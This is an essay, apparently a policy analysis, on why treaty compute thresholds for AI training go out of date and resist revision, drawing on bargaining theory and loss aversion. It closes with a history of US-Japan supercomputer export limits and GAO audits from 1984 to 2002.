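- **The old contract is the reference point.** If the parties judge an offer by what they expected to get from renegotiation, the problem can disappear. Herweg and Schmidt show that parties who expect the best quantity in every situation, and judge by that expectation, feel no loss when they agree on it. They doubt that people can manage their expectations so perfectly. A government that expects a limit to change every two years might still mind the change less.
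- **People keep separate accounts.** A buyer who pays 2 more for something worth 3 more has to register a loss of 2 alongside the gain of 3. A buyer who saw only a net gain of 1 would have no loss to be averse to, and the parties would make every change that benefits them both.
- **The change involves a trade-off.** If the new quantity is better for the buyer and cheaper for the seller, they can adopt it at the old price and nobody loses anything.
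- **The contract cannot adapt by itself.** In the model, a court can check what the seller delivered but not how conditions have changed, so the contract cannot specify a different quantity for each situation.

Herweg and Schmidt find that a formula tying the price to an index does not help in their basic model, because the parties take the indexed price as their new reference point and still have to bargain over the quantity. Tying the quantity to an index would help if the index tracked the best quantity well. A compute threshold is more like the quantity than the price, since it is the term that goes out of date.

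The model can also favour a compromise in the original negotiations. Suppose the negotiators see a 60 per cent chance that a high limit will turn out to be right and a 40 per cent chance that a low one will. If the wrong limit is worth nothing and they can never revise their choice, the high limit gives them an expected 60 per cent of the possible benefit. A compromise that delivers 70 per cent in either case is better, even though it is never the ideal limit. In the model, this remains true when the parties can renegotiate, because moving from a compromise to the right limit requires a smaller and less painful change.

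### Does this apply to governments?

Most of this evidence comes from students playing for small sums, but in *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave the same kinds of decision tasks to elected representatives in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to people outside politics. The politicians were at least as prone to common errors of judgement as the other participants. They stuck more closely than the others to a policy presented as the status quo, and were more inclined to keep investing in a failing project because of what they had already spent.

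So people who reach high office may still have these habits. But the politicians in the study answered alone, about hypothetical cases. A government that revises an export control or a treaty has staff to work out the consequences, and its negotiators follow instructions that several ministries have agreed on.

Some scholars of international relations object that a state is an organisation with interests and has no psychology. On this view, a government that refuses a revision has probably calculated that the revision would hurt it or a group it depends on. Evidence about professional traders gives the objection some support. Herweg and Schmidt cite experiments in which market experience made people less attached to what they owned, and they accept that experienced traders are much less loss-averse. Officials who negotiate trade or arms agreements for a living might become similarly detached.

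The evidence on experience is mixed, however. Herweg and Schmidt also mention a review of 45 studies that found only weak evidence that familiarity reduces the effect, and a study of Boston's property market in which both professional investors and owner-occupiers let the price they had paid influence how they sold. Their model also needs only one loss-averse party to produce inertia, so a negotiating team that is not loss-averse can still face a counterpart, or a legislature at home, that treats every concession as a loss.

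Organisations can reproduce the separate accounts that the model requires. A trade ministry may count the chip sales that its companies would lose under a revision, while a security ministry counts the benefits of the other side's restraint. If both must approve the deal, the trade ministry can block it even when gains elsewhere outweigh the lost sales. From outside, this would look much like loss aversion, even if no individual involved were loss averse.

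That resemblance makes it hard to find loss aversion in the historical record. Bartling and Schmidt could attribute the lower markups to the contract because they held the payoffs and the fallback constant, and nobody can do that with two governments. The survival of an old limit is weak evidence of bias, since unbiased parties may also have reasons to keep it. The evidence would be stronger if officials rejected a revision presented as a cut in what they had, then accepted the same terms, with the same alternatives, as part of a new agreement, because interests alone would not explain the reversal.

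Loss aversion probably affects the individuals who make these decisions, but nobody has yet measured how much of that effect carries over to the decisions of governments. Negotiators have reason to think about how they present a revision, but a better presentation may not win over a government that would actually be worse off.

### The reversal test

People who oppose changing a limit can check their reasoning for this bias. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test in *The Reversal Test* (2006), an applied ethics article mainly about whether enhancing human intelligence would be good. Someone who thinks it would be bad to raise a quantity asks whether it would also be bad to lower it. If they answer yes, they are claiming that the present level is the best available, or close to it, and should be able to explain why. If they cannot, they have reason to suspect that they favour the present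 level just because it is the present one.

An official might defend a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by arguing that a higher one would let risky models escape scrutiny and a lower one would burden small developers. Both concerns are reasonable, but together they imply that the round number legislators chose in 2023 still strikes the right balance years later. That is unlikely, given how quickly the largest training runs and the efficiency of algorithms have changed.

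The official may have a good reason to keep the current threshold. Bostrom and Ord accept that transition costs and the risk of unforeseen harm can both justify leaving things as they are. For instance, companies may have built their compliance programmes around 10²⁵, or estimates of algorithmic progress may be too uncertain to show which new number would be better. But transition costs must be weighed against the benefits of a better threshold, so they become less persuasive as those benefits grow.

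Better algorithms also loosen a fixed compute threshold, because they let developers train more capable models with the same compute. If the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, the threshold at the end of the year allows what 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have allowed at the start. An official who would have refused to raise it to that level at the start, because of what such models could do, has the same reason to lower it to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the end. If the official also opposes lowering it, they may be attached to the number rather than to the level of safety it once provided.

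Bostrom and Ord also devised a "double reversal test" for people who believe they have good reasons to keep the status quo. Suppose a new training method makes models more capable for the same compute, and officials halve the threshold to keep the rule as strict as before. A few years later, a patent dispute forces developers to abandon the method. If the officials would rather keep the lower threshold than restore the old one, and the burden of another change is not the reason, they seem to prefer a stricter rule than the one they started with. They should then ask why they had not wanted to lower the threshold before the new method appeared.

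These tests work on the views of one person, or of an institution with a single position. They cannot diagnose a split like the one between treaty members who want 10²² FLOP and those who want 10²⁷. Each member could easily pass the test, and the old number would still stay in place.

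## Why might parties without any bias leave an outdated limit in place?

An old limit can survive because every proposed replacement would leave at least one government worse off. If each government has a veto, that is enough to block a change, even if nobody involved is loss averse.

### A limit that two states cannot move

Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10²⁵ FLOP, and the limit stays there unless two states both agree to change it. The stricter state prefers 10²⁴ and the laxer state prefers 10²⁶. Each state judges a limit by how many factors of ten it is from its own preferred limit, so a limit ten times too high is as bad as one ten times too low.

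A lower limit would be worse for the laxer state and a higher one worse for the stricter state, so they cannot agree on any change. Suppose that better algorithms lower both states' preferred limits by half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 3.2, which is close to the slower estimates of algorithmic progress.

| Year | Stricter state prefers | Laxer state prefers | New limits both would accept |
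|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | None |
| 1 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | None |
| 2 | 10²³ | 10²⁵ | None |
| 3 | 3.2 × 10²² | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ |
| 4 | 10²² | 10²⁴ | 10²³ to 10²⁵ |

For two years the limit gets worse for the stricter state, while the laxer state has no reason to lower it. In year three the limit is half an order of magnitude higher than the laxer state wants. The laxer state will therefore accept any new limit down to half an order of magnitude lower than it wants, a range of 10²⁴ to 10²⁵. The stricter state would welcome any limit in that range.

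Where they end up in that range depends on who makes the offer. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models local votes on public spending in which one party makes a proposal and voters either accept it or get a fall-back. If the stricter state could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer in year three, it would propose a limit just above 10²⁴. The laxer state would propose 3.2 × 10²⁴. Either way, the limit falls by no more than a factor of ten, although both states' preferred limits have fallen by a factor of 32.

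The deadlock lasts longer when preferences are further apart or technology moves more slowly. If the preferred values fell tenfold a year, it would end after one year. If a third state with a veto preferred 10²⁷, the deadlock would last four years at the original pace, because that state's preferred value would take that long to fall to 10²⁵.

The outcome also depends on the fall-back, which applies if there is no new agreement. Romer and Rosenthal note that the law generally sets it, for example at zero spending or last year's spending. Suppose the treaty had no lasting limit, and both states expected runs of 10²⁸ FLOP without a new agreement. The laxer state would accept any limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁸ at the outset, so a stricter state that made the offer could get exactly the limit it wanted. But if the talks failed, both would be worse off than under the old limit.

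The two states could also end the deadlock by bargaining over another issue at the same time. The stricter state might offer chip licences or access to data centres in return for a lower limit. The model leaves out such trades, so it applies best where governments cannot or will not make them.

### When today's concession becomes tomorrow's fall-back

The two states in this example think only about the current year. A government that looks further ahead has to consider whether it could undo a concession later. When an agreement stays in force until the parties replace it, each deal determines what happens if the next negotiation fails. Economists call this an endogenous status quo.

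Suppose a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks makes a tighter limit worth 2 to the laxer state this year. There is an even chance that the danger will pass. If it does, the stricter state will want to keep the tighter limit, and the laxer state will lose 5 before it can get the old limit restored. The expected loss of 2.5 exceeds the gain of 2, so the laxer state refuses a limit that both states want now. It would accept if the old limit returned automatically after a year.

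*A Dynamic Theory of Collective Goods Programs* (Baron, 1996) analyses a legislature that decides by majority and starts each session from the programme it last enacted. *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2011) studies two parties with shifting preferences who choose between two policies in each period. The existing policy stays unless both vote to change it.

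In one numerical example, both parties prefer the same policy on average, one strongly and the other only slightly. Their preferences conflict 34 per cent of the time, but they vote for different policies 77 per cent of the time. The fall-back matters only when the parties disagree, and whenever they do, the party with the weaker preference wants the other policy. That party therefore defends the other policy even in many periods when it would rather have the one it prefers on average.

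This behaviour reinforces itself, because a party that expects more vetoes also expects the existing policy to last longer and so has more reason to fight over it. Dziuda and Loeper (2016) report that negotiations can reach complete gridlock even between parties with very similar preferences, if both are patient enough. Requiring more parties to agree makes the problem worse, because the most extreme parties then decide the outcome and also defend their preferred fall-back harder. The problem disappears in the model under simple majority rule, since one pivotal voter can always reverse a change.

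The model fits some compute limits better than others. It assumes that preferences fluctuate around a fixed average, whereas algorithmic progress keeps lowering the limit that states prefer. In the two-state example, a laxer state that accepts 10²⁴ in year three will consider 10²⁴ ideal a year later, so it has little reason to regret accepting it. It has more reason to be wary of a tighter limit justified by something that could reverse, such as a security scare or a rival's lead in chips.

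Dziuda and Loeper's results favour temporary changes when the circumstances behind them are short-lived and do not recur. A change that lapses on a set date does not affect the next negotiation, so both parties can vote for what suits them now. When circumstances persist for years and then change back, their results suggest tying the fall-back to those circumstances. A single fixed fall-back can then do worse than letting the last agreement stand, because an agreement from the start of a long dangerous period will suit most of that period. In their example, letting the last agreement stand had only a small advantage.

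Governments use both kinds of fall-back in their domestic budgets. *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions* (Bowen, Chen et al., 2016) contrasts mandatory spending, which continues until legislators change it, with discretionary spending, which stops unless they renew it. A lasting rule can appeal to a party that expects to lose influence, because its opponents cannot end the rule just by refusing to renew it.

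### Uncertain winners

A government may also refuse a revision because it does not know whether it would gain. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) illustrates this with an economy in which 40 per cent of people work in an industry that a trade reform would help and 60 per cent work in one that it would hurt. A third of the people in the second industry would gain by moving to the first, so the reform would leave 60 per cent of all people better off by 0.2 each and the rest worse off by 0.2. But if the people in the second industry do not know which of them would gain, each expects to lose about 0.07 on average, and this majority votes against the reform.

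Nobody in the second industry knows which third of them will gain. Each person there expects to lose 0.067, so they all vote against the reform and defeat it. Voters can also make the opposite mistake and adopt a reform that most of them come to regret. But then they find out how they fared and can repeal it, whereas if they reject a reform, they never learn how they would have fared. Fernandez and Rodrik cite Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where businesses opposed trade liberalisation beforehand and defended it once it was in place.

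Their example uses majority voting, but a similar problem can arise when two governments each have a veto. Suppose one is sure to gain 3 a year from a lower compute limit. The other sees a one-in-three chance of gaining 2 a year, if its developers turn out to be good at efficient training, and a two-in-three chance of losing 2. It expects to lose 0.67 a year, so it vetoes the change.

The government might agree to a one-year trial. Its expected loss in the first year would still be 0.67, but it would keep the new limit only if it turned out to gain. The chance of that gain is worth 0.67 in each later year, so the trial breaks even after two years. The old limit would have to return automatically if either side objected, or the government could be stuck with the new one.

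### Holding out for a better deal

Governments that expect an agreement to last have more reason to fight over its terms. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models two states choosing between two deals. Both states prefer either deal to none, but each has a different favourite, and they hold out until one gives in. If the states care a lot about the future, the deal is easier to enforce, because a state that cheats could lose years of cooperation. But each state also gains more from getting its favourite deal, and the loss from waiting is smaller by comparison.

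If the states do not settle at once, the average delay in years is

T = d / [r(1 + c₁ + c₂ − d)]

Here d is how much more a state gets each year from its preferred deal than from the other, r is the yearly discount rate, and c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses in a year without a deal. The benefits of either deal add up to 1 a year. In Fearon's example, d is 1, each state loses 5 a year, and r is 10 per cent, so the average delay is one year. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, the average delay would be five years.

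The formula also suggests that revising a limit could take longer than agreeing on the first one. An outdated limit still does some good, so waiting is less harmful than it would be with no treaty. If each state loses 0.5 a year instead of 5 and the discount rate is 10 per cent, the average delay rises from one year to ten.

In the two-state example, the stricter state could prolong the deadlock by refusing an early offer in order to get a lower limit later. Suppose the laxer state offers 3.2 × 10²⁴ in year three, but the stricter state expects to be able to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer in year five, when the laxer state will prefer 3.2 × 10²³. If 10²⁵ is still in force then, the laxer state will accept a limit as low as 10²². If they have already revised the limit to 3.2 × 10²⁴, it will accept nothing below 3.2 × 10²². By refusing the first offer, the stricter state accepts a limit that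 is half an order of magnitude higher for two years, then gets a limit that is half an order of magnitude lower. A patient government would refuse if it expected the later limit to last more than two years.

These delays depend on how the states bargain. Fearon's model allows only two deals and has other equilibria in which the states agree sooner. States that can agree on a deal between those two may also settle faster, although long delays remain possible when neither knows how much the other loses by waiting.

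The history of trade talks fits the idea that negotiators withhold concessions until they have to make them. In the Kennedy Round of tariff negotiations, the key concessions came in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. Fearon notes that deadlines the negotiators set themselves had been largely useless. In the later Uruguay Round, even the deadlines Congress set passed without agreement.

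Fearon also finds that states settle sooner when a deal will be useful for less time. Negotiators could therefore find it easier to agree on a three-year compute limit than on one they expect to last for decades.

### Approval at home

Negotiators also have to satisfy people in their own countries. In 1988, the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain with each other abroad and with legislatures, ministries and interest groups at home. He called the set of deals that a country's domestic groups would approve its "win-set". Two countries can reach an agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

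Suppose the laxer state's legislature has to ratify any new limit, and always prefers a limit half an order of magnitude higher than its government does. The government is ready to lower the limit soon after year two. The legislature's preferred limit doesn't fall to 10²⁵ until year three, so it blocks any change for another year.

A small win-set can also help a negotiator, who can refuse to concede more by saying the legislature would never accept it. The other side may not know whether that is true. If both sides use this tactic, they can end up with positions that don't overlap.

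### Preparing for the next negotiation

Governments can also change their bargaining position before talks start. *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements* (Beccherle and Tirole, 2010) models two regions that set their own policies first and negotiate pollution limits later. In the model, both regions pollute more because each chooses its early policy partly with the negotiation in mind.

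One reason is what Beccherle and Tirole call brinkmanship. A region that has built dirty power plants will pollute more if the talks fail, so the other region will pay more to avoid failure. Each region also prepares partly for failed talks, and because it would pollute more in that case, it has less use for early investment in cleaner equipment. Finally, if each extra tonne does more damage than the last, a region that commits to high pollution gives the other a reason to cut back, which Beccherle and Tirole call "raising rival's cost".

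A government expecting talks on AI could apply the same reasoning to data centres. If it builds a very large one, the other side has more to fear if the talks fail and may offer better terms. But the effect on rivals might be different, because more pollution from one region makes the other's restraint more valuable, while a rival that sees a large new data centre may decide to build one as well.

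Beccherle and Tirole find that putting off negotiations can lead to more pollution than never negotiating, even though the eventual agreement reduces pollution. They predict that regions will hand out too many permits for future pollution, and recommend limiting such permits if a full treaty can't be reached. Long-term licences for large training runs would pose a similar problem. When a government that had issued them entered talks, companies at home would expect to keep their licences or be compensated.

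*On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) describes the hold-up problem. A country that has already invested in clean energy can cut emissions cheaply, so others press it to accept a lower allowance. A country that expects this pressure invests less before the talks. In the University of Oslo's *Professor of economics*, Harstad gave the example of Denmark, which had invested heavily in wind power, and Poland, which had little renewable energy. When EU countries discussed how to share emission cuts, Poland argued that Denmark could make them more easily.

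In Harstad's model, a series of short agreements can leave everyone worse off than no agreement, because each new negotiation discourages investment. This is more likely when many countries take part and the technology is expensive and long-lasting. Harstad acknowledges that there have been only two global climate agreements to learn from, so the case rests mainly on theory.

Harstad's remedy is to make commitments strict and keep them in force while countries negotiate new ones. If talks fail, a country that has invested can tolerate the old commitments, so it has a stronger bargaining position than one that has not invested and badly needs a new deal. The countries then agree to looser limits that suit current conditions, but the prospect of falling back on the stricter ones has already given them a reason to invest. To outsiders, this might look like governments repeatedly breaking their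 promises.

Harstad reaches a different conclusion about fall-backs from Dziuda and Loeper because they study different problems. A temporary change works well when governments fear being stuck with a concession after circumstances change back, while a lasting and demanding commitment works better when they have to invest years ahead. Members of a compute agreement could face both problems if they had to build monitoring systems and also respond to passing scares. They could then make the main limit permanent and put an end date on emergency changes.

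The ratchet effect can also make participants hide what they can do. Soviet factory managers held back production because planners would raise the next target if they beat the current one. If regulators lower a compute threshold whenever a developer shows that it can get more capability from less compute, developers have a reason to keep efficient methods secret. Developers who want a higher threshold have a reason to train larger models than they need if regulators raise it to keep up with the largest training runs.

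Companies may also stock up before a control takes effect. Reuters reported in August 2024, citing unnamed sources, that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used in AI chips, because they expected American restrictions. The restrictions followed in December. The companies may only have wanted to avoid a shortage, but their stocks could still have affected later talks. A country with a year's supply can wait longer for a deal, and will give less in return for permission to buy more.

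### Baseline dates

If an agreement sets each country's limit as a share of what it already has, negotiators have to choose a baseline date for measuring that amount. They calculate later cuts or allowances from the figure on that date, so a country benefits from having a high one.

Suppose a country owns 100 units of AI chips when talks are announced and 150 when the treaty is signed. The treaty allows each country to keep 80 per cent of the chips it owned on a baseline date. If that date is the day of the announcement, the country may keep 80 units and must give up 70. If it is the day of signature, the country may keep 120, more than it had when the talks were announced.

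Choosing a date before anyone expected a treaty removes this incentive, but it favours whoever was ahead at the time. The Kyoto Protocol measured most countries' emissions against 1990. Russian industry shrank sharply after the Soviet Union collapsed, so Russia received an allowance far larger than its actual emissions. With an early date for chips, a country that built its data centres later would instead have to make deep cuts, even if it had never tried to influence the talks.

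Moving the baseline at every revision brings back the ratchet effect. If negotiators base each new allowance on past use, a country that carefully stays below its allowance gets a smaller one next time. Keeping the original baseline avoids this, but its figures become less relevant over time. Negotiators could instead average use over several past years, which would weaken the incentive for a last-minute build-up but not remove it.

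A single compute threshold for everyone avoids national baselines, but it still needs a starting date. A developer that expected a ban like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, which exempts existing models, would have a reason to finish its largest training run before the ban began.

### How to tell strategy from bias

Loss aversion and strategic bargaining both predict that old limits will last too long, but they can predict different responses to a temporary cut. A government that refuses a permanent cut because it fears being unable to reverse it should accept the same cut for one year if the old limit returns automatically. A loss-averse government might still refuse, since even a temporary cut is a loss.

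The size of a revision can also help show whether the parties are biased. In the two-state example, unbiased states in year three would settle on a limit no higher than 3.2 × 10²⁴, the value that the laxer state prefers, because both would gain by going at least that low. Stopping at 8 × 10²⁴, when both still wanted a lower limit, would fit Herweg and Schmidt's finding that loss-averse parties change terms by too little. However, researchers would need to know what each state really wanted, and governments have reasons to hide it.

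Timing can also help distinguish these motives. If governments are holding out, concessions should come in a rush just before a deadline that neither side can extend. If they are positioning themselves, companies or ministries should build up stocks before a baseline date and slow down afterwards. Loss aversion alone would produce neither pattern. Large demands for compensation are weaker evidence of motive, because a loss-averse government may truly feel that it needs the money, while a strategic one may be exaggerating.

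Internal records can provide more direct evidence that a government is choosing to wait because it expects the other side to give in first. In a June 1955 memo on the arms race with the Soviet Union, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output indefinitely. He thought this gave the United States bargaining power it should not give up easily. Fearon cites the memo as a clear case of such waiting.

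## What happened when governments revised the supercomputer limits of 1984 to 2006?

Export controls on computers provide the longest record of governments revising a compute threshold. The United States had to agree on some limits with Japan and set others alone. Computers improved so fast that each limit was soon out of date. Officials who wanted to raise a limit had to deal with a foreign partner, rival departments and eventually Congress.

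### The arrangement with Japan

American companies had the supercomputer market almost to themselves until the early 1980s, when Japanese firms began to compete. American export controls would have achieved little if Japan sold similar machines freely, so in 1984 the two governments agreed to coordinate their exports to other countries. The *Japan Supercomputer Procurement Agreement (1990)* separately covered the Japanese government's purchases.

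*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the US Commerce and Defense departments, reports that the export arrangement had no published threshold at first. For seven years the two governments kept a list of roughly the ten fastest computers and added new machines that exceeded 100 million floating-point operations per second. American manufacturers could not read the terms and came to see licensing decisions as arbitrary. Congress demanded a published definition in 1988. The Commerce Department proposed one that year and another in 1990, but neither became final before the two governments renegotiated in 1991.

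The two governments then defined a supercomputer as any machine rated at 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) or more. Engineers calculated the rating from a computer's design by working out how fast each processor could do arithmetic, adjusting for the length of the numbers it handled, and combining the results. In *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls*, Fitzwater (1991) announced that each government would consult the other before every supercomputer export to a country that posed a security or proliferation concern.

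By early 1993, ordinary engineering workstations were passing the limit of 195 MTOPS. When President Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics that February, an employee challenged him to lift the limit because the company's products now exceeded it.

### Why 1,500 and not 2,000?

In September 1993 the Clinton administration proposed raising the threshold that defined a supercomputer to 2,000 MTOPS. American companies had lobbied for exactly that figure for six weeks, according to HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993). Their lobbyists warned that tens of thousands of new machines would ship later that year and overwhelm the Commerce Department with licence applications.

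American and Japanese negotiators met in October and agreed by December on a limit of 1,500 MTOPS. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), which put this limit into American law, attributed it to an agreement with the country's partner and said the United States was still seeking 2,000.

Sources disagree about the reason for the lower figure. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) write in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, that Japan objected to Washington's decision to liberalise on its own and would accept a limit of only 1,500. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, credits lobbying by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which wanted tighter controls. Japan's refusal is the better explanation. The agency may have helped, but if Washington had given in to its own officials,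 it would have had little reason to announce that it was still seeking 2,000.

Japan's motives are harder to establish because the surviving accounts come from Americans. In 1995, when the two sides were arguing about the next increase, US industry officials complained that Japan was stalling to protect its manufacturers from stronger American competitors (Odessey 1995, *Relaxation of Export Controls on Computers Will Go Ahead*). Those officials had an interest in blaming protectionism, and Japan also had security reasons to be wary of faster computers in China.

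The United States and Japan had raised the limit almost eightfold, although the United States wanted a tenfold increase. Herweg and Schmidt's model predicts that loss-averse parties will make changes late and stop short, but the result would have been the same if the Japanese government had simply preferred a lower limit.

The missing 500 MTOPS soon hardly mattered. Goodman and colleagues estimated that by mid-1995 governments could no longer control the spread of computers below 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. With or without the missing 500, the limit would have been less than half of the lowest one they considered enforceable.

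### The threat to end the arrangement

The United States began another review in February 1995. In July the State Department proposed ending the arrangement unless Japan accepted a higher limit, according to Yomiuri Shimbun's *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers* (1995), an opinion article that quoted a leaked memo. The memo's reasoning was that the arrangement might not be worth keeping if the new threshold was so high that American companies had a near monopoly above it.

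This was an argument about the reversion point. Without the arrangement, the United States could set any limit it wanted, and Japan would lose its right to be consulted about American sales to Japan's neighbours. If American companies faced little Japanese competition above the new limit, the United States would lose much less. But the State Department had written the memo to other American agencies, and there is no public evidence that anyone made the threat to Japan.

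Disagreement within the US government caused some of the delay that year. The Defense and Commerce departments wanted to relax the controls, but the Energy Department and the arms-control agency were opposed. A Japanese delegation visited in early August, before the Americans had settled on a position, and went home without a proposal.

Clinton announced the new American policy in October. According to Arquilla's *Between a Rock and a Hard-Drive* (1996), the arrangement required Japan's assent, but Japan had contributed nothing to the policy beforehand and had not yet approved it. On 4 December a Commerce Department official said that talks with Japan had ended successfully and that the United States would put its policy into effect. Odessey reported that officials would not say whether Japan had adopted the American limits or the two sides had settled the matter some other way.

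The arrangement survived, and the United States got the policy it had announced. In 1998 Japanese officials told American auditors that Japan required licences to export computers above 2,000 MTOPS to certain destinations, a threshold Japan had rejected five years earlier. The United States may have used its stronger fallback to get its way, but Japan may also have concluded that a limit of 1,500 MTOPS was no longer enforceable.

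### Four tiers of countries

The policy took effect in January 1996 and replaced the single definition with different rules for four groups of countries. Exports to Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Exports to Tier 2, which included South America and South Korea, needed one for computers above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 4 countries such as Iran and Libya could buy almost nothing.

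Tier 3 covered about fifty countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Without a licence, exporters could sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers there, but only up to 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers. Exporters had to decide whether each buyer was civilian or military.

The 7,000 figure came from the Stanford study, in which Goodman and colleagues looked for a range where a limit could work. The range ran from the performance of computers too common for governments to track up to the performance that important military work required. A limit below the range would be unenforceable, and one above it would release computers capable of that work. In mid-1995 the bottom was 4,000–5,000 MTOPS and the top was about 7,000, where a group of weapons-research applications began. Another group, of military operations, began at 10,000. But Goodman and colleagues expected the bottom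 to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000, which would close the range.

They therefore recommended a review at least every twelve months. They noted that the government had tended to put reviews off until industry had built up a great deal of pressure.

*Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) was the first of several audits by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. The auditors found that the Stanford study lacked data to support its claim about uncontrollable computers, and that the administration had not assessed what countries such as China could do with faster machines. Officials could not explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 when their own study had concluded that computers below 4,000 could not be controlled. Licences issued for these computers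 fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997.

### Congress adds a waiting period

In February 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister announced that the ministry had obtained American supercomputers for a nuclear weapons laboratory. Silicon Graphics had sold them without a licence, and its chief executive said Russian officials had described the work as environmental science. Media reports put the machines at about 4,500 MTOPS, a speed at which the sale needed a licence only if the buyer was military. In April an official testified that 47 American supercomputers were in use in China. According to Johnston, these revelations helped supporters of tighter controls in Congress put new rules into the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, which passed in November 1997.

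The act required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before they sent any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Four departments then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a licence. The Commerce Department also had to check on each of these computers after delivery.

The president could raise the notification level only after sending Congress a report and waiting six months. The report had to cover whether other countries sold computers between the old level and the new one, all the significant military uses of such computers, and how those uses would affect American security.

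This procedure made the existing limit the baseline. Anyone who wanted a higher limit had to show what the country would give up by raising it, but nobody had to justify keeping the existing one. The administration's baseline was instead what foreign buyers could already get. In its view, they could already get computers above the old limit, so raising it would not give up anything the United States still had.

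The table gives the limits for tier 3 in MTOPS.

| In force by | Licence for civilian buyers above | Licence for military buyers above | Advance notice above (to February 2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | None |
| February 1998 | 7,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| February 2000 | 12,300 (20,000 announced) | 6,500 | 6,500 |
| End of August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 12,500 |
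| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 12,500, then 28,000 from February |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | – |

Because of the waiting period, the two limits changed at different times. In August 2000 the administration immediately raised the licence limit to 28,000 MTOPS, but the notification level stayed at 12,500 until the following February. During those six months, a company that wanted to sell a 20,000 MTOPS computer to a Chinese university needed no licence but still had to give notice, and a single department could reinstate the licence requirement by objecting.

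Notices seldom led to a licence requirement. From November 1997 to August 1999, the government approved 4,092 computers above 2,000 MTOPS for tier 3 countries, including 1,924 for China. Only 141 of the 4,092 had needed a licence because of a possible military or other sensitive use.

The checks after delivery also became a burden. By January 2002 the Commerce Department had a backlog of about 700 checks, and a department official testified that some of the computers awaiting inspection were no longer advanced enough to fall under the controls.

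Congress cut its notice period to 60 days in October 2000, as McLoughlin and Fergusson record. The Bush administration announced the limit of 190,000 on 2 January 2002, and it took effect on 5 March.

### What the auditors found

The administration's first report under the act, in July 1999, justified new limits of 6,500 and 12,300 MTOPS. GAO's *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999) traced these limits to products that Intel was about to release. Manufacturers expected a computer with four of the new Pentium processors to reach 6,250 MTOPS and one with eight to reach 12,251, just under the new limits.

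By October 1999, a single Motorola processor was rated at 2,469 MTOPS and one from AMD at 2,130. The limit for military buyers and the notification level were both still 2,000 MTOPS because the waiting period had not ended, so a rule that Congress had written for supercomputers now applied to a desktop computer with one of these chips.

But the auditors did not conclude that the administration was right to raise the limits. The administration's report discussed the importance of a strong American computer industry but left out the required assessment of how foreign military use would affect national security. It also relied on the claim that computers below the new limits were too widely available to control, without defining "widely available" or "controllable". The Defense Department said machines with four or eight processors would sell in the millions, but an industry forecast that the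 department itself had used put sales in 2000 at about 550,000 four-processor machines and fewer than 200,000 eight-processor machines.

The administration defended the lack of an assessment by arguing that militaries used computers of every speed, so no limit could separate harmless machines from dangerous ones. The audit's examples support this argument. Designers of strike aircraft were using 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, and some weather forecasting needed more than 20,000. To prevent all these uses, a limit would have had to stay below 4,000 MTOPS, and according to the Stanford study's estimate, such a limit had been unenforceable since 1995.

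GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) identified a deeper problem, which was that engineers had learned to link ordinary computers into clusters that worked together on one task. A Commerce Department advisory committee reported in May 1999 that clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS. The civilian limit was 7,000 MTOPS at the time and rose to only 28,000 in August 2000. An institute in India, a tier 3 country, already had a cluster.

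Replacing a supercomputer with a cluster was harder than the 70,000 figure suggests. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory told the auditors that clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, operators had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. The controls could still delay a foreign laboratory and add to its work, though they could not keep it below 28,000 MTOPS.

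GAO also judged the president's two reports of 2000 inadequate. They covered single computers but not clusters, listed only some of the military uses, and again left out how those uses would affect American security. GAO recommended that a panel of experts look for a better system. The Commerce and Defense departments replied that they were already reviewing the matter, but produced no documents to show it.

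### Changing the measure

Three reviews in late 2000 and 2001, by the GAO, a Pentagon advisory board and a Washington research institute, recommended abandoning MTOPS. The rating measured a processor's theoretical performance. It did not measure how quickly a computer could fetch data from memory or pass it between processors, which often determines how fast the machine solves a real problem.

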